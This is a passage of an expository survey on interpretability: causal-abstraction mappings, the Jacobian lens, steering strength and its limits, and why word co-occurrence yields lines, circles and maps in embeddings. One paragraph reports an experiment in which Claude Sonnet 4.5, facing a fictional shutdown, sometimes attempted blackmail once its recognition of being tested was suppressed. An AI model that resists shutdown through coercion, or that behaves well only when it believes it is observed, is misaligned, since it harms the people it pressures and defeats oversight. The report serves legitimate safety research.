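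Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using the task with Mary and John on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear mapping, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear mappings came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly along with the model's accuracy on the task.

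That difference is a practical reason to use rotations, but Sutter and colleagues could not derive a principled reason from it. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may perform part of the task. The large nonlinear probe in Hewitt and Liang's control task has a similar problem.

Testing a mapping on data that differs from its training data is a useful check. The nonlinear mapping failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that a researcher can learn one from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. A mapping that still works on new names, sentence forms and tasks is therefore much better evidence about the model.

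*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the general approach and reports that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable nonlinearly. The circles of weekdays fit this finding, because a rotation can isolate the plane of each circle. The restriction to rotations therefore has some empirical support, but a successful swap cannot prove it, because the method assumes it.

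*Parasite Features* (2026) found that linear mappings can connect causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, a mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether its verb was singular or plural. False connections were more likely with mappings that combined a rotation with a more general linear step. The paper still recommends these mappings where rotations fail, provided that researchers check for false connections.

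### Directions for what a model might say

Unlike DAS, which is used to find a direction that produces the desired answers on a task, the Jacobian lens finds directions without reference to a particular task. It measures how small changes to an activation affect the model's later output on average. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), which is based mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

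A Jacobian is a table of rates. It records how much each number in the final activation changes when someone nudges each number in an earlier one. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t),

where t is the token they nudge and t′ is the same token or a later one. They averaged over all such pairs in 1,000 prompts. The model's unembedding matrix W turns final activations into scores for every token in its vocabulary, so each row of WJ(ℓ) is a vector for one token. If v is the vector for "spider", adding a small vector d to the activation changes the score for "spider", now or later in the text, by about v·d on average. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to mention spiders from whatever the concept is doing in one particular sentence.

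*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that this averaged vector is also the direction in which a small change of a given length raises the average score fastest. The lens vectors are therefore writing directions by construction, so it is unsurprising that they can change the model's output. A harder test is whether they also affect intermediate steps that never appear in the output.

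To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers estimated how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activation contained, then exchanged the two amounts. With V as the matrix whose columns are the two vectors, V⁺ as its pseudoinverse and c = V⁺h as the two amounts, the swap is

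h′ = h + V(c′ − c),

where c′ is c with its entries exchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" vector might simply contain some of the direction for "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two swaps worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier, as expected if the model identifies the animal before retrieving its number of legs.

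The researchers then obtained a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. A combination of lens vectors accounted for only 10–15% of the variance in this direction, but that part affected the answers more than the rest did. Swapping it alone changed 61% of answers as predicted, while swapping the remainder changed 28%. When the researchers kept the concept's lens components at their original values throughout the run, swapping the remainder changed only 6% of answers as predicted.

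A single swap can also affect several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

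An experiment with eight short passages in different languages most clearly shows the difference between what can be read from a model's representations and what the model uses. With a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the researchers asked the model to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. This is evidence that the direction was a causal mechanism for some tasks but not for others.

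Experiments on line breaks gave a similar result. When the model had to state the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it only had to continue the text with suitable line breaks, the numbers did not appear and the swap had no effect. This fits the earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku handles line breaks using a separate curve in its representations, which it need not express in words.

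The researchers also tested whether the lens vectors were necessary by projecting out the ten most active ones at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results.

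In another experiment, a fictional executive planned to shut down Sonnet 4.5, which had material it could use to blackmail the executive. Without intervention, the model said in 71% of runs that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test had therefore contributed to its good behaviour, though it still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds.

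The title of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. The paper compares this selection to the thoughts that people can describe and use deliberately. The analogy concerns function. The researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and the experiments don't depend on the answer.

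These swaps are less exposed than DAS to the problem Liu and Chen demonstrated, because the researchers did not fit the lens vectors to the questions they tested. The swaps could still create unnatural activations, especially when applied at every token over many layers. The lens also covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model. Such representations may not exist there, or the lens may be unable to detect them. Neel Nanda's invited commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

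## Scaling, adding and extending a direction

Swapping a component between two inputs keeps it within the range that real text produces. Steering can push it outside that range, and researchers often raise the steering strength until the output changes. The results are relevant to Olah's two conditions, scaling and addition.

### What a large dose leaves of the context

Most transformers normalise the activation before each attention and MLP step, and once more before scoring the possible next words. In its simplest form, normalisation divides the activation by its length. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), where the first number is the feature we steer and the second holds everything else about the text. Adding 0, 3 and 30 times the direction (1, 0) gives (3, 4), (6, 4) and (33, 4). After normalisation these become (0.60, 0.80), (0.83, 0.55) and (0.99, 0.12).

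Steering leaves the second number at 4, but the later layers receive it as 0.80, then 0.55, then 0.12 as the strength increases. Raising the strength from 3 to 30 increases the first number they receive by only 0.16. At high strengths, then, steering harder adds little of the feature and mainly shrinks the signal from the rest of the context.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that adding αv at every token of the prompt makes the model's prediction approach the same one for every prompt as α grows. Each later layer reads a normalised input, so the amount it adds to the residual stream stays bounded while αv keeps growing. By the final layer, αv makes up almost all of the residual stream, and the next-word scores approach those that v alone would produce. In experiments on eleven language models, the average loss on web text rose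 with α and then levelled off, as the proof implies.

They also recorded the most likely next words at a strength of 200. These included "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for a "math" vector, "ecstatic" and "laughter" for "joy", and "thieves", "absurd" and "truth" for "lying". The lists show which words the vectors make likely, but the last one isn't evidence of the model's opinion about lying.

### Why words rise and then fall

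At lower strengths the effect depends on the prompt as well as the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed it in a simplified model that has no normalisation and has learned its training data perfectly. Each word y gets a score M(y), its average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. Steering with a difference of means then gives

P(y) at strength α ∝ P(y) at strength 0 × exp(αM(y)).

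Suppose that only three words are possible. The word "table" has a score of −1 and a starting probability of 90%, "happy" has a score of 1 and a starting probability of 9%, and "ecstatic" has a score of 2 and a starting probability of 1%.

| Strength | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

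As the strength increases, a word gains probability as long as its score is above the average score, weighted by the current probabilities. That average also rises, so every word except the highest-scoring one eventually loses probability. The combined probability of the two joyful words rises from 10% to nearly 100% without falling, but the model ends up repeating one of them.

In experiments on real models, most of the concept words examined showed the same rise and fall. The share of responses that expressed the concept, as judged by another language model, mostly followed an S-shaped curve. It sometimes departed from the curve when a full stop or a dash became the most likely next token and the output degenerated.

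The theory also explains why a useful range of strengths exists. For small α, the increase in the model's average loss is proportional to α², so halving α reduces that increase to a quarter but reduces the effect on the concept only to about half.

Some vectors have less orderly effects. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a strength at which behaviour flips, a best strength and a strength at which the text collapses. In Qwen2.5 models, stronger emotion steering also produced Chinese words. For desperation, these words described searching and fumbling but didn't name the emotion. The meaning carried over into Chinese, which is some evidence that the vector encodes more than a set of English words.

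*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found three patterns among five traits. Autonomy and deference strengthened as the dose increased, until the output collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate doses, then settled into a qualitatively different behaviour at high ones. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration only made the model ask the user fewer questions, without replacing them with other actions. Probe accuracy did not predict which pattern a trait followed. The risk calibration probe accounted for more variance than the deference probe (0.795 against 0.737), but only the deference vector steered successfully.

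The paper also concludes that the point of collapse depends on a vector's direction as well as its size. In its example, a multiplier of 3 caused collapse with the deference vector but not with the autonomy vector. However, the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so size alone could explain the difference.

When scaling a vector changes its meaning, the change can be easy to miss. *How Language Models Choose Sides* describes a case where the system's instructions specified the present tense and the user asked for the past. Steering towards the system's instructions at moderate strength produced answers in the present tense. At higher strengths, the model often avoided the past tense by writing in the future tense, which an automatic check could still count as a success. At those strengths, "avoid the past tense" describes the vector's effect better than "follow the system".

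### Flat stretches and steady slopes

Near an ordinary activation, the effect of steering is approximately linear. Venkatesh and Kurapath write the change in the output scores from adding αv to the activation as αJv, where J is the Jacobian of those scores with respect to the activation. The range over which this approximation holds varies and has to be measured.

In the small version of GPT-2, Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research took the activation for the last of ten tokens early in the network, rotated it in a random direction without changing its length, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moved the activation by about two thirds of its length. When the rotation started from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions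 began to change at once.

Superposition could explain the plateaus, because later layers have to filter out interference between overlapping features. A random push spreads small changes over thousands of features, perhaps too small to cross any threshold. A push concentrated on a few features should therefore have an effect at a smaller size. An early test seemed to confirm this, since pushes towards another real activation changed the output at smaller sizes than random pushes did. The author later doubted that result, because differences in the baselines may explain much of it. The plateaus might also show only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unusual inputs.

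If plateaus are common, the lack of effect from a small change along a direction is poor evidence that the model doesn't use that direction. Plateaus also make it unlikely that doubling the change will double the effect on any single prompt.

Averages over many prompts can look much smoother. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation in a Llama model's response to steering along directions for five moral concerns. But the response to each prompt need not be linear. If the outputs for 100 prompts flipped abruptly, each at a different steering strength, the share that had flipped could still rise in a straight line. The slopes also differed a great deal. Steering along the general directions for authority and loyalty barely changed the output, while steering along ten SAE features for each concern had a clear effect.

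Sadeghi and Becker tested another linear prediction. They assumed that behaviour responds only to the part of the added vector along the difference of means, and calculated how well 14 directions would steer when they all disturbed unrelated text by the same amount. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 across the six model-concept combinations. But for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, the calculation predicted less than half of the advantage that intermediate directions had over the difference of means, so a component perpendicular to the difference of means also contributed.

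The clearest case of a steady response comes from Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui, who in 2024 found directions for numeric attributes such as a person's year of birth. When they moved the activation for the philosopher Karl Popper along one of these directions, the model gave increasingly late years of birth. A monotonic response is weaker than a linear one, because equal steps need not add equal numbers of years, but it is much more specific than a general shift in tone. Position along the direction affects which number the model produces, and this supports interpreting the direction as a causal mechanism over the range they tested.

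### One vector for four tasks

In November 2026 Hewitt reported two experiments aimed at Olah's conditions. The first produced a single vector v that steers a language model for only the first of four tasks when scaled to length α₁, only the second at α₂, and so on. One task was to write in a negative tone when asked for, say, a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Another language model judged the result. Hewitt chose a negative tone because ordinary answers already tend to be positive.

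The vector comes from gradient descent on the kind of objective described earlier for optimised vectors. Hewitt measures drift from the model's usual predictions with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In effect, the same v has to satisfy four such objectives, one at each length.

The second experiment produced two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task, but their sum steers it towards a third task unrelated to either. If the vectors were features that combine by addition, their sum should have produced both behaviours.

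A network of three units can show how this is possible. Let x and y be the amounts of the two vectors in the activation, and let the strengths of three behaviours be

ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x + y − 1).

The first vector alone, with x = 1 and y = 0, gives (1, 0, 0). The second alone gives (0, 1, 0), and both together give (0, 0, 1). Doubling the first vector alone gives (2, 0, 1), which also switches on the third behaviour. With more such units, a network could switch behaviours at several strengths. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and only the cut-off at zero is nonlinear. Transformers have hundreds of thousands of units that work in a broadly similar way, so it is unsurprising that such vectors can exist. It was far from obvious, though, that a search would find them for ordinary steering tasks in commonly used models.

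The earlier objection was that optimised vectors are artificial. Hewitt replies that anyone who relies on a distinction between natural and artificial vectors should define "natural" formally and show that the definition excludes optimised vectors. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist.

Such a definition is hard to give without begging the question. If we required a vector to have the same kind of effect at every strength, the scaling condition would be true by definition. We could instead require that removing the vector undoes what adding it does. Reference-free preference steering, a training method described in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), has something like this built in, because it trains both with the vector added and with it projected out. That still leaves open whether the model uses the vector on ordinary text. A more promising definition would ask whether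 activations on ordinary text vary along the vector from one passage to another, and whether this variation correlates with the behaviour in question. Hewitt's vectors might fail such a test, in the same way that some directions found by DAS worked through pathways that are normally dormant.

So the experiments show that when adding v makes a model write negatively, we cannot infer, as people often do, that v is the model's direction for negativity or that 2v would make the text more negative. They do not refute the claim that features found in ordinary text add and scale, and Hewitt agrees that some directions may be truly linear. Hewitt advises researchers to expect that a model may process any intervention in a complex way, and to rely on thorough evaluation of the results.

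### Why steering works for some behaviours and inputs

Ordinary vectors at ordinary strengths are also unreliable. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that a vector's effect varies widely between inputs, and that on some inputs it makes the intended behaviour less likely. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vectors were differences of means from Llama 2 7B Chat, now an old model.

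One of two measurements on the training examples that predicted which behaviours would steer reliably is how well the differences between paired answers agree with one another. Suppose three pairs of answers for one behaviour differ by (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5) and (2, 0), while three pairs for another differ by (2, 6), (2, −6) and (2, 0). Averaging the differences gives both behaviours the same steering vector, (2, 0). For the first behaviour, the vector is within about 14 degrees of every pair's difference. For the second, it is about 72 degrees away from two of the three differences, so it represents most of the examples poorly.

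The second measurement is the distance between the two groups along the steering vector, relative to the spread within each group. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) later used this index in work on reducing the search for good steering settings.

Braun also made vectors from seven types of prompt. For each behaviour, the vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer using one prompt type tended to be hard to steer using the others. This suggests that the difficulty depends more on how the model represents the behaviour than on how the examples are worded. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a linear direction poorly approximates that representation, which may be nonlinear.

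*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* gives a different explanation, in which every concept keeps a straight direction but the directions overlap. It starts from the difference between a particular text's activation and the activation of a fluent text that expresses the desired concept. This difference is the central axis, and other concepts contribute to it as well. For example, making one answer more cheerful might require the change

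(4, 0) = (3, 2) + (1, −2),

where (3, 2) is the contribution of cheerfulness and (1, −2) that of informality. The second coordinates cancel.

The steering vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) both lie 14 degrees from the axis, but the first deviates towards cheerfulness and the second towards informality. According to the hypothesis, the first falls in a "sensitive sector", where the deviation helps the concept to appear, while the second may delay or suppress it. For another answer, the same total change (4, 0) might be the sum of (3, −2) for cheerfulness and (1, 2) for informality, in which case (4, −1) would fall in the sensitive sector instead of (4, 1). A researcher who knows only the total change can therefore measure how far a steering vector deviates from the axis, but cannot tell whether the deviation will help. In higher dimensions the deviation can point in any direction around the axis,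 which is why the hypothesis describes a cylinder.

The cancellation is not evidence for the hypothesis, because when vectors add up to another vector, their components perpendicular to it must sum to zero. The empirical claim is that the direction of the deviation matters, and the paper reports support for this from 100 concepts and several models and steering methods. It also notes that other researchers have found that separation between the groups does not consistently predict steering, which counts against treating Braun's second measurement as a general rule. The two explanations are compatible, since a behaviour could have a curved representation and also overlap with other behaviours.

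### Continuing past the fitted range

None of these studies fitted a direction on part of a scale and then checked it against the rest. Image models allow that check, because a researcher can prompt for the missing part and compare the pictures. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) ran this check on FLUX.1, a family of text-to-image models. They chose concepts with five ordered stages, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, or ages from preteen to elderly. They generated images of all five stages from the same starting noise, so that little but the concept changed.

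The activations for the middle stages lay off the straight line between the two ends. When the researchers steered along the line, the picture tended to stay at the first stage and then jump to the last. They therefore fitted a curve. An encoder e assigns each activation x a single number, its position along the concept, and a decoder γ turns positions back into points in activation space. Steering by α then means

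x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

If γ is a straight line, this reduces to adding αw for a fixed vector w. If γ is a curve, the vector added for a given α depends on the starting point. On one version of the model, using the curve raised a score from 0.108 to 0.170, where the score measures how well the change in the picture matches the change in wording. It also reduced the distance from reference images, on a standard measure, from 47.9 to 28.6.

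The researchers then left the later stages out of the fitting and steered towards them. The curve came much closer to the omitted stages, while the fixed direction moved further from them as the strength grew. This result is more informative than the comparison between two known ends because the fitting did not use the targets. It shows that a curve fitted to some of the model's states can predict others. But FLUX.1 could already draw all the omitted stages when prompted, so the test does not show that the model can draw a stage unlike anything in its training data.

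### What an extreme output can show

If a direction also works on withheld values, that is good evidence that the model uses it. In the latitude example, shifting the representation of "Oslo" as far south as Rome should make the model give Oslo the same hours of daylight as Rome, and shifting it as far as Nairobi should make the model say that Oslo's days are nearly equal in length all year. If both predictions hold and unrelated answers stay the same, later layers are using the direction as latitude over that range.

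If adding a vector twenty times as long makes the model describe Oslo as a desert, the researcher should try adding the same vector on "Toronto" and on a sentence about cooking. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' proof implies that all three prompts lead to the same predictions when the added vector is long enough. If the model would give the same answer to any prompt, that answer isn't evidence of what the model represents about Oslo. The answer might show which words the vector is associated with, such as words for heat if the vector represents south, but that association could come from the examples used to make the vector.

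Even a moderate change along a direction makes the model produce statements that conflict with what it would otherwise assert. When a model gives Popper a later year of birth after such a change, the answer shows how the later layers respond to the input the researcher altered, rather than a hidden belief about Popper. The same applies to Claude 3 Sonnet's description of itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

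Nonsense output under a strong intervention is equally weak evidence that a model lacks an accurate map of the world. A model with an accurate and consistent map would also produce nonsense if the intervention erased the name of the city from its context.

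## Why text statistics produce lines, circles and maps

Steering experiments show what a direction does in a trained model, but not why training produced it. Much of the reason seems to be how often any two words occur near each other in text. Word2vec and GloVe, two methods from the 2010s, use only this information to give each word a static embedding, a single vector that doesn't depend on context. These vectors reproduce the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen", and researchers have also found circles and maps in them.

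### Analogies from independent attributes

Both methods start, in effect, from a large table with a row and a column for every word. If P(i) is the probability of word i, and P(i, j) is the probability that i and j occur within a few words of each other, the entry for the pair is roughly

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))].

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is 0 when two words occur together as often as they would by chance and positive when they occur together more often. Training finds vectors whose dot products reproduce the table as closely as the number of dimensions allows. *Analogies Explained* (2019) proved that analogies follow from this and gave explicit error terms.

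Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, treat a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as male or royal, each of which independently affects which other words occur nearby. Independent effects multiply in the ratio, so they add in its logarithm. Suppose that words have only two attributes, with a = +1 for male and −1 for female, and b = +1 for royal and −1 for common. If

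PMI(i, j) = 0.25aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ,

then the vectors (0.5a, b) reproduce the table exactly. "King" is (0.5, 1), "man" is (0.5, −1) and "woman" is (−0.5, −1), so king − man + woman = (−0.5, 1), which is the vector for "queen".

Without the logarithm, the analogy would fail. The table would contain products such as (1 + saᵢaⱼ)(1 + tbᵢbⱼ), where s and t are the strengths of the two attributes. Multiplying this out gives an extra term, st(aᵢbᵢ)(aⱼbⱼ), so the vectors need a third coordinate proportional to ab. Apart from a common factor, that coordinate is +1 for "king" and "woman" and −1 for "man" and "queen", so king − man + woman gives 3 instead of the −1 for "queen". On a standard set of 19,544 analogies, vectors that Korchinski and colleagues built from Wikipedia did better with the logarithm than without it.

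The theory also explains why analogies still worked in a 2020 experiment by Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues, who deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 entries in the table. Only 256 of those entries are for pairs that differ in gender alone. Deleting them barely changes the vectors, because the gender coordinate of "king" depends on how often it occurs with all the other words. Real vocabularies, however, have no word for most combinations of attributes, and words such as "bank" have several meanings. The missing words turned out to matter little, since analogies still worked in a simulation with 12 attributes when only 15% of the possible words existed.

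### Four seasons on a square

Gender in this model has two values, but dates and places vary continuously. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extended the approach to such concepts. They use a normalised co-occurrence score that is close to the PMI but stays between −2 and 2:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)].

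A pair of words scores −2 if the words never occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they occur together three times as often as chance predicts. The PMI in the last case would be 1.10.

Earlier work had shown that word2vec approximately finds the top eigenvectors of this table, M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers v, one for each word, that multiplying by M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the embedding. With v scaled to length 1, a word's coordinate is its entry in v times √λ. A d-dimensional embedding keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

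The central assumption is that co-occurrence depends only on distance in time or space. January and February, for example, should occur together about as often as November and December. An idealised table for the seasons could look like this:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Autumn | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Winter | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

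Multiplying the table by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (4, 0, −4, 0), so this list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. The same holds for (0, 1, 0, −1). The other two eigenvectors, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), have eigenvalue 0 and contribute nothing. Scaling the first two to length 1 and multiplying by √4 gives each season two coordinates:

- spring: (1.41, 0)
- summer: (0, 1.41)
- autumn: (−1.41, 0)
- winter: (0, −1.41)

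These are the corners of a square, and their dot products reproduce the table. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the axes fits equally well, so neither axis is a unique season direction.

The entries 1, 0, −1, 0 are the values of a cosine at quarter turns, and 0, 1, 0, −1 are those of a sine. The same waves appear for any number of evenly spaced points on a cycle. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place, and shifting a wave gives another wave of the same frequency. For month x, the coordinates are

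a₁cos(2πx/12), a₁sin(2πx/12), a₂cos(4πx/12), a₂sin(4πx/12), …

The first pair goes around a circle once a year and the second goes around twice. The sizes a₁, a₂ and so on depend on how co-occurrence falls with distance. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially, so the slowest waves are the largest. A plot of the two largest components therefore shows a circle, and adding a third bends the circle into a saddle. Unlike months, years do not repeat, so they form an open curve.

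The assumption holds fairly well for months. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the analysis on a smaller Wikipedia sample. The average score for each interval accounted for 87% of the variation in the pairs' scores. The predicted positions of the months on the first two circles had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual ones, compared with 0.35 with shuffled labels.

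Karkada and colleagues also found the predicted circle of months and curve of years in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For the 48 contiguous US states, the largest components varied slowly across the map, as predicted. Some components had other origins. The largest one for states in Gemma mostly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from one-token names, so the researchers left it out.

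### Why a linear probe can read a curve

A linear probe can read a year from these curved representations because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. If x runs from −1 to 1, then

x = (2/π)[sin(πx) − ½sin(2πx) + ⅓sin(3πx) − …].

Each sine is one coordinate of the embedding, up to a scale factor, so the probe only has to learn the weights. The first sine alone leaves 39% of the variance in x unexplained, three leave 17%, and ten leave 6%. Latitude and longitude can be read the same way from waves across a map, but they need more components. Karkada and colleagues' formula implies that halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places.

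They tested the formula on word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, fitting each probe on 60 years and testing it on the others. The error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. With 60 components, the probe could fit its training years perfectly, but its errors on the other years rose sharply unless a ridge penalty was used.

As with character counts, a linear probe can be accurate even when the representation is curved, so extrapolating from it is unreliable. The sum of sines repeats every 2 units, so at x = 1.2 it gives −0.8. Embeddings of years don't wrap around like this, but a combination of waves that is nearly straight over one century may bend in the next.

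### A circle of months without month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months. They set the scores for all pairs of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and recomputed the 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them came close to the original scores.

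The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order from a table containing only those words and the months, again without the scores for month pairs. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough to recover it.

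Karkada and colleagues explain this with a latent variable, a quantity that affects the text without being one of its words. Here it is the time of year, t. Each seasonal word i has its own peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is largest at zero. If t is the only link between two words, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

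where K depends only on the interval between their peaks. The symmetry that the theory began by assuming is now a consequence of the latent variable, and it covers every seasonal word. As the number of seasonal words grows, so do the eigenvalues of the yearly waves, while deleting the month pairs always changes the same 144 entries. In a table of the 12 months and 100 seasonal words, that is 144 entries out of 12,544.

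The result depends on the limited number of dimensions. With 25,000 dimensions, the embeddings would have room to reproduce the artificial zeros, but with 1,000 they mostly reproduce patterns that many words share. The experiment changed the table rather than the text, although the paper's abstract describes the change as removing sentences. Removing the sentences would also delete other evidence, such as a mention of snow beside "December and January".

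### What next-word training adds

A language model predicts the next word using word order and context, which co-occurrence tables ignore. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why training on next-word prediction should also produce parallel directions. The paper models text using hidden yes-or-no concepts. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines some of these concepts, such as royalty, and leaves others open, such as gender.

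The first reason relies on Park and colleagues' formula for the final layer, which gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king" as the dot product of the final activation h with the difference between the two words' vectors. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of the feminine word against the masculine one are the same, both for this pair and for "woman" and "man". In a model that has learned these odds, the two difference vectors must have the same dot product with the h of each such context, so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of those activations. But real odds vary with the context, so this condition is hard to meet.

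The second reason applies when the context determines the value of the concept. If the context shows that the ruler is female, "king" should have a probability near zero, so training keeps raising the score of "queen" relative to "king" without reaching a limit. Gradient descent then turns the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" towards the direction that separates female from male contexts by the widest margin, much as logistic regression does when its penalty shrinks. The difference between "woman" and "man" turns the same way because the model predicts those words from the same two kinds of context.

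Jiang and colleagues prove this only for a simplified part of the training problem. They also ran simulations beyond that part, with three to seven concepts that depended on one another at random, and the difference vectors for a concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passages was more similar to the difference between French and Spanish words than to unrelated concepts, but the similarities were much lower than in the simulations. Like Park and colleagues' theory, the argument covers only the last layer.

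### Frequency and linear relations

Neither theory predicts which facts a particular model will represent linearly. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the answer in the training data. They studied about two dozen relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation they fitted a linear map,

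o ≈ Ws + b,

from the subject's activation s in a middle layer to the final activation o that produces the answer. They then used the map to edit s so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet.

The success rate of these edits correlated strongly with how often a relation's subjects and answers occurred together in the training data (r = 0.82), and less strongly with the individual frequencies of the subjects (0.66) and answers (0.59). More than 90% of edits typically worked once a relation's pairs had occurred together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, this held whether the pairs reached the threshold early or late in training.

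The link between linear maps and training frequency is strong enough that the maps can be used to estimate the frequency. A statistical model fitted to OLMo's linear maps estimated how often answers occurred in GPT-J's training data, and 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. When the estimates used GPT-J's accuracy and confidence instead, 42% were that close.

These are correlations, though. Nobody retrained a model with some facts made rarer, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, even though only 44% of edits to that relation worked and a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. So the model can recall a relation without a single linear map that works for most of its cases, which is consistent with Smith's argument about the strong hypothesis.

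### Word statistics or a recovered variable

If counting words produces circles and maps, finding them in a language model may show only that the model has learned the counts. Nava and Wyart (2026) make this case for categories in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. Words that are close in a taxonomy, such as "tree" and "plant", occur together more often than distant ones. They derive from this that the largest components should first separate plants from animals, then birds from fish. They found this pattern in word2vec embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B.

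Nava and Wyart's model also reproduced the finding by Park's group that the step from "animal" to "bird" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Park's group had expected this because it would let a model change the kind of animal without changing whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation may be useful to the model but did not arise for that reason. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) extends the deflationary case to published probes for place and time, because static embeddings can match much of their success.

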